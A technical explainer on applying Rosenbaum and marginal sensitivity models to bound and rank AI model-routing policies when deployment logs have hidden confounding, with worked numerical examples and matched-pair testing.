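# Rosenbaum sensitivity bounds for ranking AI policies from confounded deployment logs

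## Why deployment logs can misrank AI policies

Many AI services run several models and must decide which one should answer each request. An operator who wants to improve that decision will naturally look at the log of past requests, which records the model that handled each one and how the request turned out. But whatever steered a request towards a particular model may also have made it easier or harder to answer, and the log may not record it. Rosenbaum sensitivity analysis, which Paul Rosenbaum introduced in 1987 for studies without random assignment, is a statistical method for this situation. The analyst sets a limit, Γ (gamma), on how strongly unrecorded factors may have influenced the assignment, and works out which conclusions still hold. *Selecting and Ranking Individualized Treatment Rules with Unmeasured Confounding* (Zhang, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to ranking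 assignment rules, with examples from malaria control in Nigeria and late retirement. No published study appears to have applied it to logs of AI systems, although the problem there has the same form.

### Systems, policies and values

A system is any AI model or agent that can handle a request. Two are enough for most purposes: the incumbent (system 0) and the challenger (system 1). For each request, the log records some features X (such as the request's text, its language or the customer's subscription), the system A that handled it, and an outcome Y, such as a user's rating or whether a test suite passed. Higher values of Y are better.

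A policy r is a rule that takes a request's recorded features and returns a system. "Send everything to system 1" is a policy, and so is "send code to system 1 and the rest to system 0". Statisticians call this a treatment rule. The logging policy is the process that assigned requests to systems while the log was being made. It need not be written down, and it may combine a router (software that picks a system for each request) with users' habits and staff interventions.

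Each request has two potential outcomes, Y(0) and Y(1): how it would turn out with system 0, and how it would turn out with system 1. Under a policy r the relevant one is Y(r), the potential outcome for the system that r picks. The value of the policy is the average of these over all requests,

V(r) = E[Y(r)],

which for a success-or-failure outcome is simply the success rate the operator would see if r handled everything. To rank policies is to rank their values.

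The log contains only one of the two potential outcomes for each request. Routing researchers have often avoided this problem by running every candidate system on every query. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, object that such data are too expensive to collect and go out of date as new models arrive, so they train a router on records of a single system per query. The operator has the same kind of records, and learning from them works only if the log was generated under certain conditions.

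### When a log identifies a value

There are three standard conditions, which Zhang and colleagues set out for treatment rules in general.

The first is consistency, Y = Y(A), which means that the logged outcome is the one the system would have produced on that request under any policy that sent it there. Consistency fails if a single model name covers two versions of the model. The second is positivity, which means that for every combination of recorded features, the logging policy must have given each system some chance of receiving the request. If every French request went to system 0, the log contains no evidence about how system 1 performs on French. The third is the absence of hidden confounding, also called ignorability. Among requests with the same recorded features, which system got a request must be unrelated to how that request would have turned out under either system. A hidden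 confounder violates this condition because it is an unrecorded factor that affects both the assignment and the outcome.

Write π(a, x) for the probability that the logging policy sent a request with features x to system a. Under the three conditions,

V(r) = E[ Y · 1(A = r(X)) / π(A, X) ].

The symbol 1(A = r(X)) equals one when the logged system is the one r would have picked, and zero otherwise. For each request on which the log and the policy agree, the estimator divides the outcome by the probability of the assignment that occurred. It counts all other requests as zeros and averages over the whole log. If a quarter of the requests of some kind went to system 1, each of those counts four times, for itself and for three similar requests that went to system 0.

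For requests with features x, positivity keeps the divisor above zero. Weighting then gives the average outcome among the requests that went to system r(x), and by consistency this is the average of Y(r) among them. The third condition is needed to extend that average to all requests with features x. Without it, the formula still returns an average, but only for the requests that the logging policy sent to r(x).

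Tsiourvas and colleagues assume both the second and the third condition. Their method adjusts for the part of the old routing that the recorded query can explain, but not for the rest. Whether the assumption holds for language models is unsettled. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats routing as this kind of causal problem and lists as an open question whether adjusting for the prompt and the logged context is enough.

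Positivity and ignorability are in tension, especially in AI logs. Suppose a router is a fixed function of data the operator has stored, and nobody can override it. Hidden confounding is then impossible because the stored features completely determine the assignment. But positivity also fails, because identical requests always go to the same system. Comparing systems requires variation in assignment, which in practice often comes from people and circumstances outside the log.

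Random routing supplies the variation without confounding. If a router sends each request to system 1 at random with a known probability, and stores that probability, then π is known and the request can affect the draw only through π. The analyst does not need the signals that set the probability, as long as nobody changed the assignment afterwards. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) contrasts logs of ordinary use with randomised data, in which a fixed distribution picks the model, so the choice is independent of the user's unobserved state. Operators keep such experiments small because they override what users want, while logs of ordinary use grow large.

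### How hidden confounders enter AI logs

In the simplest logging policy, users pick a model from a menu. Jin and Syrgkanis give two examples of how this can confound the logs. A reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and then rate its summaries generously. In coding, a repository's difficulty or a developer's familiarity with it may affect both which assistant the developer chooses and whether the patch works.

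Users do not choose models at random. In its Economic Index report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) analyzed conversations from February 2026 and found that paying Claude.ai users chose Opus, its most capable model class at the time, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. Among developers using the API, model choice responded about twice as strongly to the task. Task type alone is not a problem if the log records it, but user experience is harder to handle. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations, as judged by Claude, about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared users within the same narrow task, and 4 points after it also controlled for model, use case and country. For experience to confound a comparison of models, experienced users would also have to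 choose different models for the same kind of task. That seems likely, but these figures do not establish it.

How well a user knows the subject is much harder to log than their sign-up date. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of some 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, found that sessions succeed more often when the user has more domain expertise.

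Manual overrides can also confound a log, even where a router makes most of the choices. *Task-to-Model Optimization for Enterprise LLM Coding Assistants* (Manoharan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a routing framework designed at PayPal that would let developers pin a model for a session or a whole repository, and let any category of task revert to the incumbent model within minutes. These are sensible safeguards, but they let people assign requests based on knowledge that isn't in the log. For example, a developer may well pin the stronger model to a repository because work there keeps going badly. The framework's list of required telemetry (model identity, tool calls, files touched, latency, test results and more) also omits the probability with which a router made its choice. For privacy, the framework recommends keeping summaries instead of raw prompts where possible. A router that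 worked from the full prompt would then have used details that are missing from the log.

The signals a router uses can also confound the logs. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), chose between a fast model and a reasoning model by conversation type, complexity, tool needs and explicit intent. Much of that is visible in the conversation, but two other influences are not. Once a user reached the usage limits, smaller versions of the models took over, so assignment depended on how much that person had already used the service. OpenAI also kept retraining the router on signals that included when users switched models, so the logging policy drifted. Switching is a useful training signal only if it is related to how well the answers serve users, and that relationship also makes it a likely confounder. The router's reach changed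 too. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and those on its cheap Go plan, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. But OpenAI has not abandoned automatic model selection. In *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*, Sood (2026) reported in November that the company's personal agents would pick a model for each task.

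GitHub has published a fuller account of a router in service, the Auto setting in its coding assistant Copilot, which selects a model for the user. *Getting more from each token*, from June 2026, describes its two components. One tracks each model's availability, utilisation, speed, error rate and cost in real time. The other is a trained routing model, HyDRA, which uses the reasoning depth, code complexity, debugging difficulty and tool use involved in a task to identify a model that can meet the quality bar.

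An analyst at a company whose programmers use Copilot can tell which model gave each response, since users can see it, according to GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection*. The analyst may also have the prompts. Nothing in GitHub's published descriptions suggests that the analyst would have HyDRA's assessment of the task or the state of each model's servers when the model was chosen. The missing assessment is the more serious loss, because the system uses it to steer harder work towards stronger models, though someone with the complete conversation could reconstruct part of it. The missing server data might not bias the comparison at all. If a model was busy for reasons unrelated to the task, diverting requests from it is close to random assignment, which is what an analyst wants. Server load becomes a confounder if busy hours bring different work, or if the load that diverted some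 requests also worsened the answers to others.

Two details of Copilot make its logs harder for an outsider to interpret. First, users can switch between Auto and a model they choose at any time (GitHub, *Copilot CLI auto model selection routes based on task*, 2026), and administrators can restrict which models are available. The usage metrics that customers received in March 2026 included Auto's choices in each model's totals, with no separate count of manual choices (GitHub, *Copilot usage metrics now resolve auto model selection to actual models*, 2026). An analyst with only those metrics could not separate the router's decisions from the users'. Second, Auto selects a model only on the first turn of a conversation and after Copilot summarizes the earlier turns. The model that answers the sixth message may therefore have been selected based on the first, and an analyst who assumes that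 Auto selects a model for every message will adjust for the wrong text.

### A better system with a worse record

Public data on coding agents give a sense of how much a recorded factor, the type of task, can distort a comparison. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 pull requests (proposed code changes) from five agents, most of them from the first half of 2025. Project maintainers accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but 66.1% of new features, and the agents did these kinds of work in different proportions. Overall, maintainers accepted 77.9% of changes from OpenAI's Codex and 61.6% from Cognition's Devin. On changes to tests, however, Devin's rate was 64.7% and Codex's was 59.6%. That difference did not pass the study's threshold for significance, and Codex had a large lead on bug fixes, so the overall order may well be right. But an operator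 who sent every kind of task to the agent with the best overall rate would be relying on an average over a mix of work that somebody else had chosen. The study could split its data by task type because that was recorded, but it had no such control for the expertise of the users or the character of the repositories.

The following example, with invented numbers, has the decisive factor missing from the log. All the requests are of one recorded type, and half of them are hard. Hard requests go to system 1 with probability 2/3 and easy ones with probability 1/3, perhaps because users who expect trouble pick the challenger. System 1 succeeds on 50% of hard requests and 90% of easy ones. System 0 succeeds on 40% and 80%. So system 1 is better by 10 points on either kind. In a log of 600 requests that follows these rates exactly, the counts are these:

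| Requests | Sent to system 1 | Successes | Sent to system 0 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (300) | 200 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Easy (300) | 100 | 90 | 200 | 160 |
| All (600) | 300 | 190 (63.3%) | 300 | 200 (66.7%) |

If system 1 handled every request, it would succeed on 70% of them, the average of 50% and 90%, while system 0 would succeed on 60%. An analyst who sees only the bottom row will wrongly conclude that the incumbent is ahead by 3.3 points.

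The inverse-probability formula does not correct the comparison by itself. Without a record of difficulty, π is estimated as 1/2 for every request, because half of the requests went to each system. Each success then counts twice, and the estimates for systems 1 and 0 are 380/600 and 400/600, the same 63.3% and 66.7% as before. If the log records difficulty, system 1's 100 hard successes count 3/2 times each and its 90 easy ones count three times each, which makes 420 out of 600, or 70%. The same calculation for system 0 gives 360 out of 600, or 60%. Storing the probability of each assignment, 2/3 or 1/3, would give the same estimates even without difficulty labels. If a coin flip had decided every assignment, each system would have received 150 hard and 150 easy requests on average, and the raw success rates would have averaged 70% and 60% without any adjustment.

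Hard requests make up two thirds of system 1's load and one third of system 0's, and either system does 40 points worse on hard requests than on easy ones. The difference in load therefore shifts the comparison by 1/3 × 40 = 13.3 points, which turns system 1's true lead of 10 points into an apparent deficit of 3.3. The ranking reverses whenever the difference in load exceeds 1/4. If hard requests go to system 1 with probability p and easy ones with probability 1 − p, this happens when p exceeds 5/8, so moderate steering is enough. If the true lead were only 2 points, p = 0.53 would be enough. Zhang and colleagues note more generally that when two treatments perform almost equally well, a small amount of hidden confounding can change the sign of the estimated difference.

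A 40-point gap between easy and hard work is also plausible. In a benchmark by Manoharan and colleagues, GLM 5.2, the cheapest per task of the five models tested, passed 100% of easy front-end tasks, 50% of medium ones and 25% of difficult ones. For Git tasks, the rates were 100%, 100% and 47%. Manoharan and colleagues also observe that easy and hard tasks can look similar in the opening prompt, so a log of prompts may fail to separate them. A user who knows the repository, or a router with access to its history, can estimate a task's difficulty better.

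The error also affects the estimated values of policies that use the recorded features. Suppose requests of this type make up a fifth of all traffic, and two policies differ only in where they send them. The policy that picks system 1 has an overall success rate 2 points higher than the other policy's, but the estimate from the log puts it 0.7 points lower.

Collecting more data makes the wrong ranking look more certain. With 600 requests, a 95% confidence interval for system 1's lead runs from about −11 to +4 points. It excludes the true lead of +10 but includes zero, so a careful analyst would withhold judgement. With 60,000 requests from the same process, the interval runs from about −4.1 to −2.6, which looks like strong evidence for the wrong system. Six million requests would narrow it to within a tenth of a point of −3.3. The extra requests reduce the sampling error, but hard work still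 goes disproportionately to system 1, so the estimate still compares the systems on work of unequal difficulty. Frauen and colleagues observe that when an automatic judge favours long answers, more judged examples likewise only make the biased estimate more precise.

A limit on how unequal the steering could have been would help. Γ sets one by bounding the ratio between the odds that hard and easy requests go to system 1. In this example, those odds were 2 to 1 for hard requests and 1 to 2 for easy ones, so the ratio is 4.

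## Rosenbaum's model and the bounds it gives on a difference in value

Computing the ratio of 4 required knowing which requests were hard. Rosenbaum's model instead assumes that the ratio is at most Γ for every pair of requests that look alike in the log.

### The model for two requests

Let U stand for all of a request's hidden confounders together. A request with recorded features x and hidden factors u went to system 1 with some probability p(x, u), so the odds of that assignment were o(x, u) = p(x, u) / (1 − p(x, u)). The model requires that for any two requests with the same x, whatever their hidden factors u and u′,

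1/Γ ≤ o(x, u) / o(x, u′) ≤ Γ.

The model also requires U to be complete, meaning that no hidden confounding would remain if the log recorded U. Yadlowsky, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Bounds on the conditional and average treatment effect with unobserved confounding factors*, point out that this requirement adds no restriction, because the pair of potential outcomes (Y(0), Y(1)) can serve as U. The model therefore restricts hidden confounding only through Γ.

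An equivalent form is a regression equation for the assignment,

log o(x, u) = κ(x) + log(Γ) · b(u),

where κ can be any function of the recorded features and b(u) lies between 0 and 1. In the hard-and-easy example, easy requests have b = 0 and odds of 1/2. Hard requests have b = 1, which multiplies those odds by 4.

The right value of Γ depends on what the log records as well as on the router. If the log in the example recorded difficulty, any two requests with the same recorded features would be equally hard, and Γ would fall from 4 to 1 without any change to the routing.

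*Simultaneous Inference for False Discovery Proportions under Sensitivity Models for Observational Studies* (2025) describes a sensitivity model as a set of patterns of hidden bias that are compatible with the data. Raising Γ only adds patterns to the set, so a ranking that holds at Γ = 2 also holds at every smaller value. As Γ rises, a ranking can disappear but cannot reverse, because the set always includes the pattern with no hidden confounding. The Γ at which a ranking first fails is its tipping value, which statisticians call the sensitivity value.

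### Matched pairs

Rosenbaum's model is easiest to use on a matched pair, which is two logged requests with the same recorded features, one handled by each system. Suppose the two requests had probabilities p₁ and p₂ of going to system 1, with odds o₁ and o₂, and that the two assignments were independent. Given that exactly one of them went to system 1, the probability that it was the first is

π = p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)] = o₁ / (o₁ + o₂).

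The last step divides top and bottom by (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Only the ratio of the odds matters, and it lies between 1/Γ and Γ, so

1/(1 + Γ) ≤ π ≤ Γ/(1 + Γ).

Zhang and colleagues state the model in this form. Here π describes a pair, unlike the logging probability π(a, x). The term κ(x) drops out because it is the same for both requests, so the analyst does not need to estimate how often the logging policy chose each system.

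At Γ = 1, π is 1/2 for every pair. At Γ = 1.5, it can be anywhere from 2/5 to 3/5. In the example, when a pair has one hard and one easy request, π is 4/5 for the hard one, which is the upper limit at Γ = 4. When the two requests are equally hard, π is 1/2.

Γ limits how strongly U may affect the assignment but not how strongly it may affect the outcome, as Frazier, Heng and Zhou (2026) also note in *Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies*. The analyst must therefore allow for a confounder that predicts the outcome perfectly.

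This can be a very cautious assumption. Lin, Fogarty and Xu (2026), in *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies*, illustrate it with a 1964 study that matched 36,975 heavy smokers to nonsmokers. In 122 pairs exactly one man died of lung cancer, and in 110 of these it was the smoker. If the confounder is a gene variant, then in the worst case every man who died in these pairs carried it and his partner did not. A Γ of 5.6 is then enough to overturn the conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer. When Lin and colleagues required each man's probability of carrying the variant, given his outcome, to lie between 10% and 90%, the Γ needed to overturn the conclusion rose to 14.5.

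The hard-and-easy example has the same slack because difficulty predicts success imperfectly. System 1 would have completed 420 of the 600 requests, and 190 of those were assigned to it. It would have failed the other 180, and 110 of those were assigned to it. The odds of assignment to system 1 were 190/230 for the first group and 110/70 for the second, which differ by a factor of 1.9. Difficulty changed the odds by a factor of 4, but it biased system 1's success rate only as much as a perfect predictor of that system's success would have if it had changed the odds by a factor of 1.9. An analyst who sets Γ = 4 will get bounds that are valid but wider than this confounder required.

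### The marginal sensitivity model

Much of the work on choosing policies from confounded data uses a related restriction, the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. (*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), for instance, uses it to search for the policy with the best worst-case value.) It compares each request with the average for its recorded features instead of with another request. Let o(x) be the odds that a request with features x went to system 1 when nothing else is known about it, which the analyst can estimate from the log. The model requires

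1/Λ ≤ o(x, u) / o(x) ≤ Λ.

In *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model*, Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) interpret Λ for success-or-failure outcomes as the largest factor by which learning a person's potential outcome can multiply or divide the odds of treatment.

If Rosenbaum's model holds with some Γ, the marginal model holds with Λ = Γ. The overall probability of assignment for features x is an average of the probabilities p(x, u), so it lies between the smallest and largest of them, and o(x) lies between the smallest and largest odds. No request's odds therefore differ from o(x) by more than a factor of Γ. Conversely, if the marginal model holds with Λ, two requests with features x can at worst have odds Λ·o(x) and o(x)/Λ. The ratio of these odds is Λ², so Rosenbaum's model holds with Γ no larger than Λ². *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability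 weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (2017) proves both relations for the case where the potential outcome serves as U.

*Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments* (2025) describes Γ as a limit on the diameter of the set of possible odds, and Λ as a limit on its radius around a reference point. The reference point, o(x), depends on the mix of requests. In the example, half the requests are hard and o(x) = 1, which is midway between 1/2 and 2 on a multiplicative scale, so Λ = 2 and Γ = Λ² = 4. If only 1% of requests were hard and users steered requests as before, o(x) would be about 0.51. The odds for hard requests would then be nearly four times o(x), so Λ would be 3.9 while Γ remained 4.

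Saying that a ranking "tolerates confounding of 2" is therefore ambiguous, because a log with Λ = 2 can have a Γ anywhere from 2 to 4. Rosenbaum's version suits matched pairs, and the marginal version suits inverse-probability weighting, where the analyst already estimates o(x).

### Bounding an average the log does not contain

Take a group of requests with the same recorded features, and let e be the share that went to system 1. The value of sending the whole group to system 1 is

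V(1) = e · E[Y(1) | A = 1] + (1 − e) · E[Y(1) | A = 0].

The log contains everything here except the last average, which is how well system 1 would have done on the requests that went to system 0. Without hidden confounding, the last average would equal the first. Yadlowsky and colleagues found the lowest value it can take for a given Γ.

They treat the unseen outcomes as a reweighted version of the seen ones. If an outcome y is twice as common among the unseen requests as among the seen ones, it gets a weight of 2. The weights must average to one over the seen requests, and Rosenbaum's model turns out to mean exactly that no weight may exceed another by more than a factor of Γ. To make the unseen average as low as possible, an adversary would give low outcomes the largest permitted weight and high outcomes the smallest. Extra weight on an outcome pulls an average down only if the outcome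 is below that average. So the cut-off between low and high outcomes is the worst-case average itself, θ. It solves

E[(Y − θ)₊] = Γ · E[(Y − θ)₋],

where both expectations run over the requests that the system did handle, (Y − θ)₊ is the amount by which an outcome exceeds θ (or zero), and (Y − θ)₋ is the amount by which it falls short. For the highest possible average, Γ moves to the other side of the equation.

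Suppose users gave system 1's answers each rating from 1 to 5 equally often, for an average of 3. At Γ = 2, the average is lowest when ratings of 1 and 2 get double weight and the rest get single weight, which gives (2 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 5)/7 = 2.57. By symmetry, the highest possible average is 3.43.

Few logs contain many requests with identical features, so an analyst can rarely solve the equation separately for each group. Yadlowsky and colleagues show that θ, as a function of x, also minimises a weighted squared error in which shortfalls count Γ times as much as excesses. Standard machine-learning methods can fit this function to the whole log at once.

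They tried the method on a survey of US adults, comparing blood mercury in 234 people who ate a lot of fish with 873 who ate little or none. Mercury was measured on a log scale, where one unit is a doubling. With no hidden confounding, the estimated effect of eating fish was 1.74. The estimated bounds were 1.27 and 2.27 at Γ = 2.7, and 0.60 and 3.19 at Γ = 20, still above zero. An earlier analysis of 234 matched pairs gave a larger estimate with no hidden confounding, 2.08, but its bounds widened faster. By Γ = 20 its 95% confidence interval included zero, while the new method's ran from 0.47 to 3.29.

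For success-or-failure outcomes the equation has a simple solution. Let s be the system's success rate on the requests it handled. Then s(1 − θ) = Γ(1 − s)θ, so

θ / (1 − θ) = (1/Γ) · s / (1 − s).

The odds of success on the unseen requests can range from the observed odds divided by Γ to the observed odds times Γ.

The marginal model gives different limits at the same number. In the density-ratio form that *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (2022) uses to compare the two, it keeps each weight between 1/Λ and Λ, while Rosenbaum's model limits only the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. System 1 in the example succeeded on 63.3% of the requests it handled. Its success rate on the others could be:

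| Restriction | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal model, Λ = 2 | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| Rosenbaum's model, Γ = 4 | 30.2% | 87.4% |
| Marginal model, Λ = 4 | 15.8% | 90.8% |

The true figure is 76.7%. Each interval contains the one above it, as the relations between Γ and Λ require.

### When the ranking of two systems fails

Stay with a single group of requests and a success-or-failure outcome. Suppose system 1 has the higher success rate in the log, s₁ against s₀. (If system 0 is ahead, swap the labels.) The ranking V(1) > V(0) fails exactly when Γ reaches the odds ratio of success,

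OR = [s₁ / (1 − s₁)] / [s₀ / (1 − s₀)].

To see that it holds below this point, let θ₁ be the lowest success rate that system 1 could have had on the requests it did not handle, and θ₀ the highest that system 0 could have had on those it did not handle. The odds of θ₁ are those of s₁ divided by Γ, and the odds of θ₀ are those of s₀ times Γ. Then

V(1) − V(0) ≥ e · (s₁ − θ₀) + (1 − e) · (θ₁ − s₀).

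When Γ is smaller than the odds ratio, θ₁ is above s₀ and θ₀ is below s₁, so both terms are positive. When Γ equals the odds ratio, θ₁ = s₀ and θ₀ = s₁, and the bound is zero.

A bound of zero does not by itself prove that the ranking fails, because the two worst cases might not be able to occur together. To prove it, we construct a case in which the systems are equally good, the log is exactly as observed, and the confounding is no stronger than Γ = OR. Suppose that each request would have had the same outcome with either system, and let that outcome be the hidden confounder. Suppose also that the logging policy was more likely to send a request to system 1 if it was going to succeed. To measure how strongly the outcome influenced the assignment, divide the odds that a success went to system 1 by the odds that a failure did. This is the odds ratio of the four counts in the log (successes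 and failures with each system), so it equals OR. The same log is therefore consistent with system 1 being better and with the two systems being equally good.

System 0 is ahead in the example's log. Its odds of success are 200/100 = 2 and system 1's are 190/110 = 1.73, which gives an odds ratio of 1.16. Two equally good systems would produce this log if system 0 got 51.3% of the requests that were going to succeed and 47.6% of those that were going to fail. The steering in the example had a Γ of 4, so an analyst who allowed for that much steering would correctly decline to rank the systems.

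The same formula shows how much confounding other leads can withstand, in logs large enough to ignore sampling error:

| Success rates in the log | Lead | Γ at which the ranking fails |
|---|---|---|
| 52% and 50% | 2 points | 1.08 |
| 70% and 60% | 10 points | 1.56 |
| 90% and 80% | 10 points | 2.25 |
| 99% and 98% | 1 point | 2.02 |

A lead of a given size withstands more confounding near the top of the scale, where it removes a larger share of the failures. The one-point lead in the last row halves the failure rate, and it withstands more confounding than a ten-point lead in the middle. The second row contains the true success rates from the example. Even if a coin flip had assigned every request, an analyst who did not know this could defend the correct ranking only up to 1.56. As a real example, the overall acceptance rates of Codex and Devin in Pinna and colleagues' data have an odds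 ratio of 2.2 when all the pull requests are pooled.

With several groups of requests, the analyst can average the groups' lower bounds, weighted by traffic, and find the tipping value of Γ at which the total reaches zero. This is safe, but the calculated value may be too low. Yadlowsky and colleagues show that combining the two worst cases loses nothing in a test of which treatment has the higher average if the outcomes under the two treatments have mirror-image distributions. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) warns that such a combination is in general not tight otherwise. With success-or-failure outcomes, both worst cases can occur at once only if every success under either system belongs to a request with the most favourable hidden factors and every failure to one with the least favourable. Each request must then turn out the same under both systems, which makes the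 difference in value zero. The combined bound for a group is therefore exact when it equals zero and too wide otherwise. This doesn't affect the tipping value for a single group, because that value depends only on where the bound reaches zero. When the total over several groups is zero, some groups usually have bounds above zero and others below, so the true tipping value is a little higher than the calculated one.

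### Comparing policies where they disagree

Two policies that use recorded features will often agree on most requests. If r₁ and r₂ send a request to the same system, its outcome is the same under both and contributes nothing to the difference in their values. Only the disagreement set, the requests that they would send to different systems, matters. Zhang and colleagues write the difference as

V(r₂) − V(r₁) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | r₂ = 1, r₁ = 0] · P(r₂ = 1, r₁ = 0) − E[Y(1) − Y(0) | r₂ = 0, r₁ = 1] · P(r₂ = 0, r₁ = 1).

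The first product covers requests that r₂ would move from system 0 to system 1, and the second covers moves in the other direction. When all the moves go one way, the other product is zero. In Zhang and colleagues' malaria example, one rule treats the youngest 20% of people and another the youngest 40%. The rules differ only for people aged 7 to 19, so their ranking depends on the sign of the average treatment effect at those ages. If one policy sends everything to system 0 and another sends code to system 1, their ranking depends only on how the systems compare on code. If code requests form a single group with a success-or-failure outcome, the tipping value is the odds ratio for code, regardless of confounding in the rest of the traffic.

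Bounding each policy's value separately and checking whether the two intervals overlap is the wrong way to compare policies. Zhang and colleagues explain why using the case r₁ = r₂, where a policy is compared with itself. The difference is zero under any pattern of confounding. But if the policy's value lies between 60% and 70%, subtracting the interval from itself gives a difference of anywhere from −10 to +10 percentage points. The subtraction lets the hidden factors be favourable for the first value and unfavourable for the second, although both values refer to the same requests.

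The error can hide a valid ranking. Suppose the requests from the hard-and-easy example are a fifth of all traffic. Policy r₁ sends everything to system 0, and r₂ differs only in sending this fifth to system 1. Suppose also that system 0 handled half of the remaining requests and succeeded on 66.7% of those too. At Γ = 1.1, the value of r₁ lies between 65.6% and 67.7% and that of r₂ between 64.9% and 67.1%. The intervals overlap almost completely, and subtracting them puts r₁ anywhere from 1.5 points behind to 2.8 points ahead. Bounding the difference directly on the disputed fifth puts r₁ ahead by 0.2 to 1.1 points. So r₁ dominates r₂ at Γ = 1.1, meaning that it has the higher value under every pattern of confounding that this Γ allows. (The true order is the reverse, because the real Γ was 4.)

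The same cancellation helps when a log has no data on some option. Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, studied logs of AI agents choosing among tools. The logging probabilities were known and nothing was confounded, but in some runs the logging policy never tried certain tools. The value of a policy that uses such a tool can't be computed. If both policies being compared would use it on the same requests, though, the unknown outcomes cancel, and the difference between their values can still be computed. Li built a fallback rule to preserve this property, and it did so in all five runs with missing tools. Conservative sampling bounds still did not certify that deploying the resulting policy would be an improvement.

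### How much the direct comparison gains

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, measured how much precision an analyst loses by subtracting intervals. In their setting, a policy either acts on a case or declines it, and the outcome is visible only if the existing policy acted. For example, a hospital learns how a patient does in a care programme only if it enrols the patient. The existing policy may rely on unrecorded information, while the proposed policy uses only recorded features.

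They split each performance measure into joint probabilities. One of these, v₀(0,0), is the probability that both policies decline a case whose outcome would have been negative. Nobody can observe the outcome of a case the existing policy declined, so v₀(0,0) is known only to lie in a range of width α. But declining such a case is correct, so v₀(0,0) is included in both policies' accuracy (the share of correct decisions) and cancels when one accuracy is subtracted from the other.

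Their theorem on interval width follows from this. Separate intervals include the uncertainty about v₀(0,0) twice, once for each policy, so for accuracy, subtracting them gives an interval at least 2α wider than the direct one. For expected utility, the 2α is multiplied by the sum of the utilities of declining a negative case and declining a positive one. The direct interval has no advantage for positive predictive value, the share of positives among the cases a policy acts on, because cases that both policies decline do not enter it. By the theorem, the gains are therefore largest where confounding leaves the most doubt about cases on which the policies agree. In simulations with small samples, the wider interval contained the true difference more often, since its extra width absorbed some of the estimation error.

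Guerdan and colleagues then applied both methods to enrolment in a care programme for high-risk patients. They used the marginal sensitivity model, not Rosenbaum's. The data were about 48,000 synthetic records that preserved the means and covariances of a real hospital dataset. Under the existing policy, physicians decided whom to enrol using an algorithm's risk score and their own contact with the patient. The proposed policy enrolled patients whenever the algorithm's cost prediction passed a threshold.

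The measure was negative predictive value, the share of rejected patients who were correctly rejected. The direct interval showed the algorithm alone doing worse than physicians with the algorithm, both overall and in every subgroup except White patients under 65. The subtracted interval, computed from the same records under the same assumption about confounding, included zero in every group except patients aged 65 and over, so it supported a conclusion only in that subgroup. The direct interval also showed a higher expected loss for the algorithm alone when wrongly rejecting a patient counted ten times as heavily as wrongly enrolling one. Guerdan and colleagues do not consider the results conclusive about either policy, because the data were synthetic and the analysis was narrow. The results are better evidence about how the two ways of computing an interval compare.

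Guerdan and colleagues also set looser limits on the unseen averages than necessary. Following *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), they let the unseen rate be anything from 1/Λ to Λ times the observed rate. For system 1 in the hard-and-easy example, Λ = 4 would allow a success rate of up to 253%, while the full marginal model allows at most 90.8%. They note that the same limits are valid under Rosenbaum's model but are not the tightest that model gives.

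### Comparing a policy with the one that made the log

In the enrolment study, even the existing policy's performance was uncertain, because judging a refusal requires an outcome that nobody observed. An operator who ranks policies by value does not have this problem. The logging policy's value is the average outcome under the assignments it made, which is the average of the logged outcomes regardless of confounding. In the example, it is 390/600, or 65%.

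The question "would this policy do better than what we do now?" is therefore easier than a comparison of two new policies. For sending everything to system 1,

V(1) − E[Y] = (1 − e) · (E[Y(1) | A = 0] − E[Y | A = 0]).

The difference in value between system 1 and the logging policy depends only on the requests that went to system 0, whose actual outcomes are in the log. The only unseen average is how system 1 would have done on those requests, whereas comparing the two systems involves two unseen averages. Yadlowsky and colleagues show that the bound on a single average is always attainable, so the bounds here are not widened by combining worst cases. At Γ = 4, system 1's advantage over the logging policy lies between −18.3 and +10.3 points. The combined bounds put its advantage over system 0 between −31.0 and +25.3 points.

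The narrower interval does not make a ranking within a single group more robust. System 0 beats the logging policy only while its worst-case success rate on the requests system 1 handled exceeds the 63.3% that system 1 achieved. The two rates become equal at Γ = 1.16, where system 0 also loses its lead over system 1.

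## Testing two policies on matched requests

The bounds in the last section treat the success rates in the log as exact. But a log is a sample, so one policy can look better than another because of luck, hidden confounding, or both. Zhang and colleagues account for both in one test. The analyst pairs similar requests, picks a value of Γ, and checks whether one policy's lead is too large to come from luck combined with the worst confounding that Γ allows. Fogarty (2016), in *Studentized sensitivity analysis for the sample average treatment effect*, designed the test for treatment effects in general, and Zhang and colleagues apply it to policies.

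### Building the pairs

*Testing Biased Randomization Assumptions and Quantifying Imperfect Matching and Residual Confounding* (2021) describes matching as a way to approximate a randomised experiment using non-randomised records. Each request appears in at most one matched pair, and the analyst forms the pairs without looking at the outcomes.

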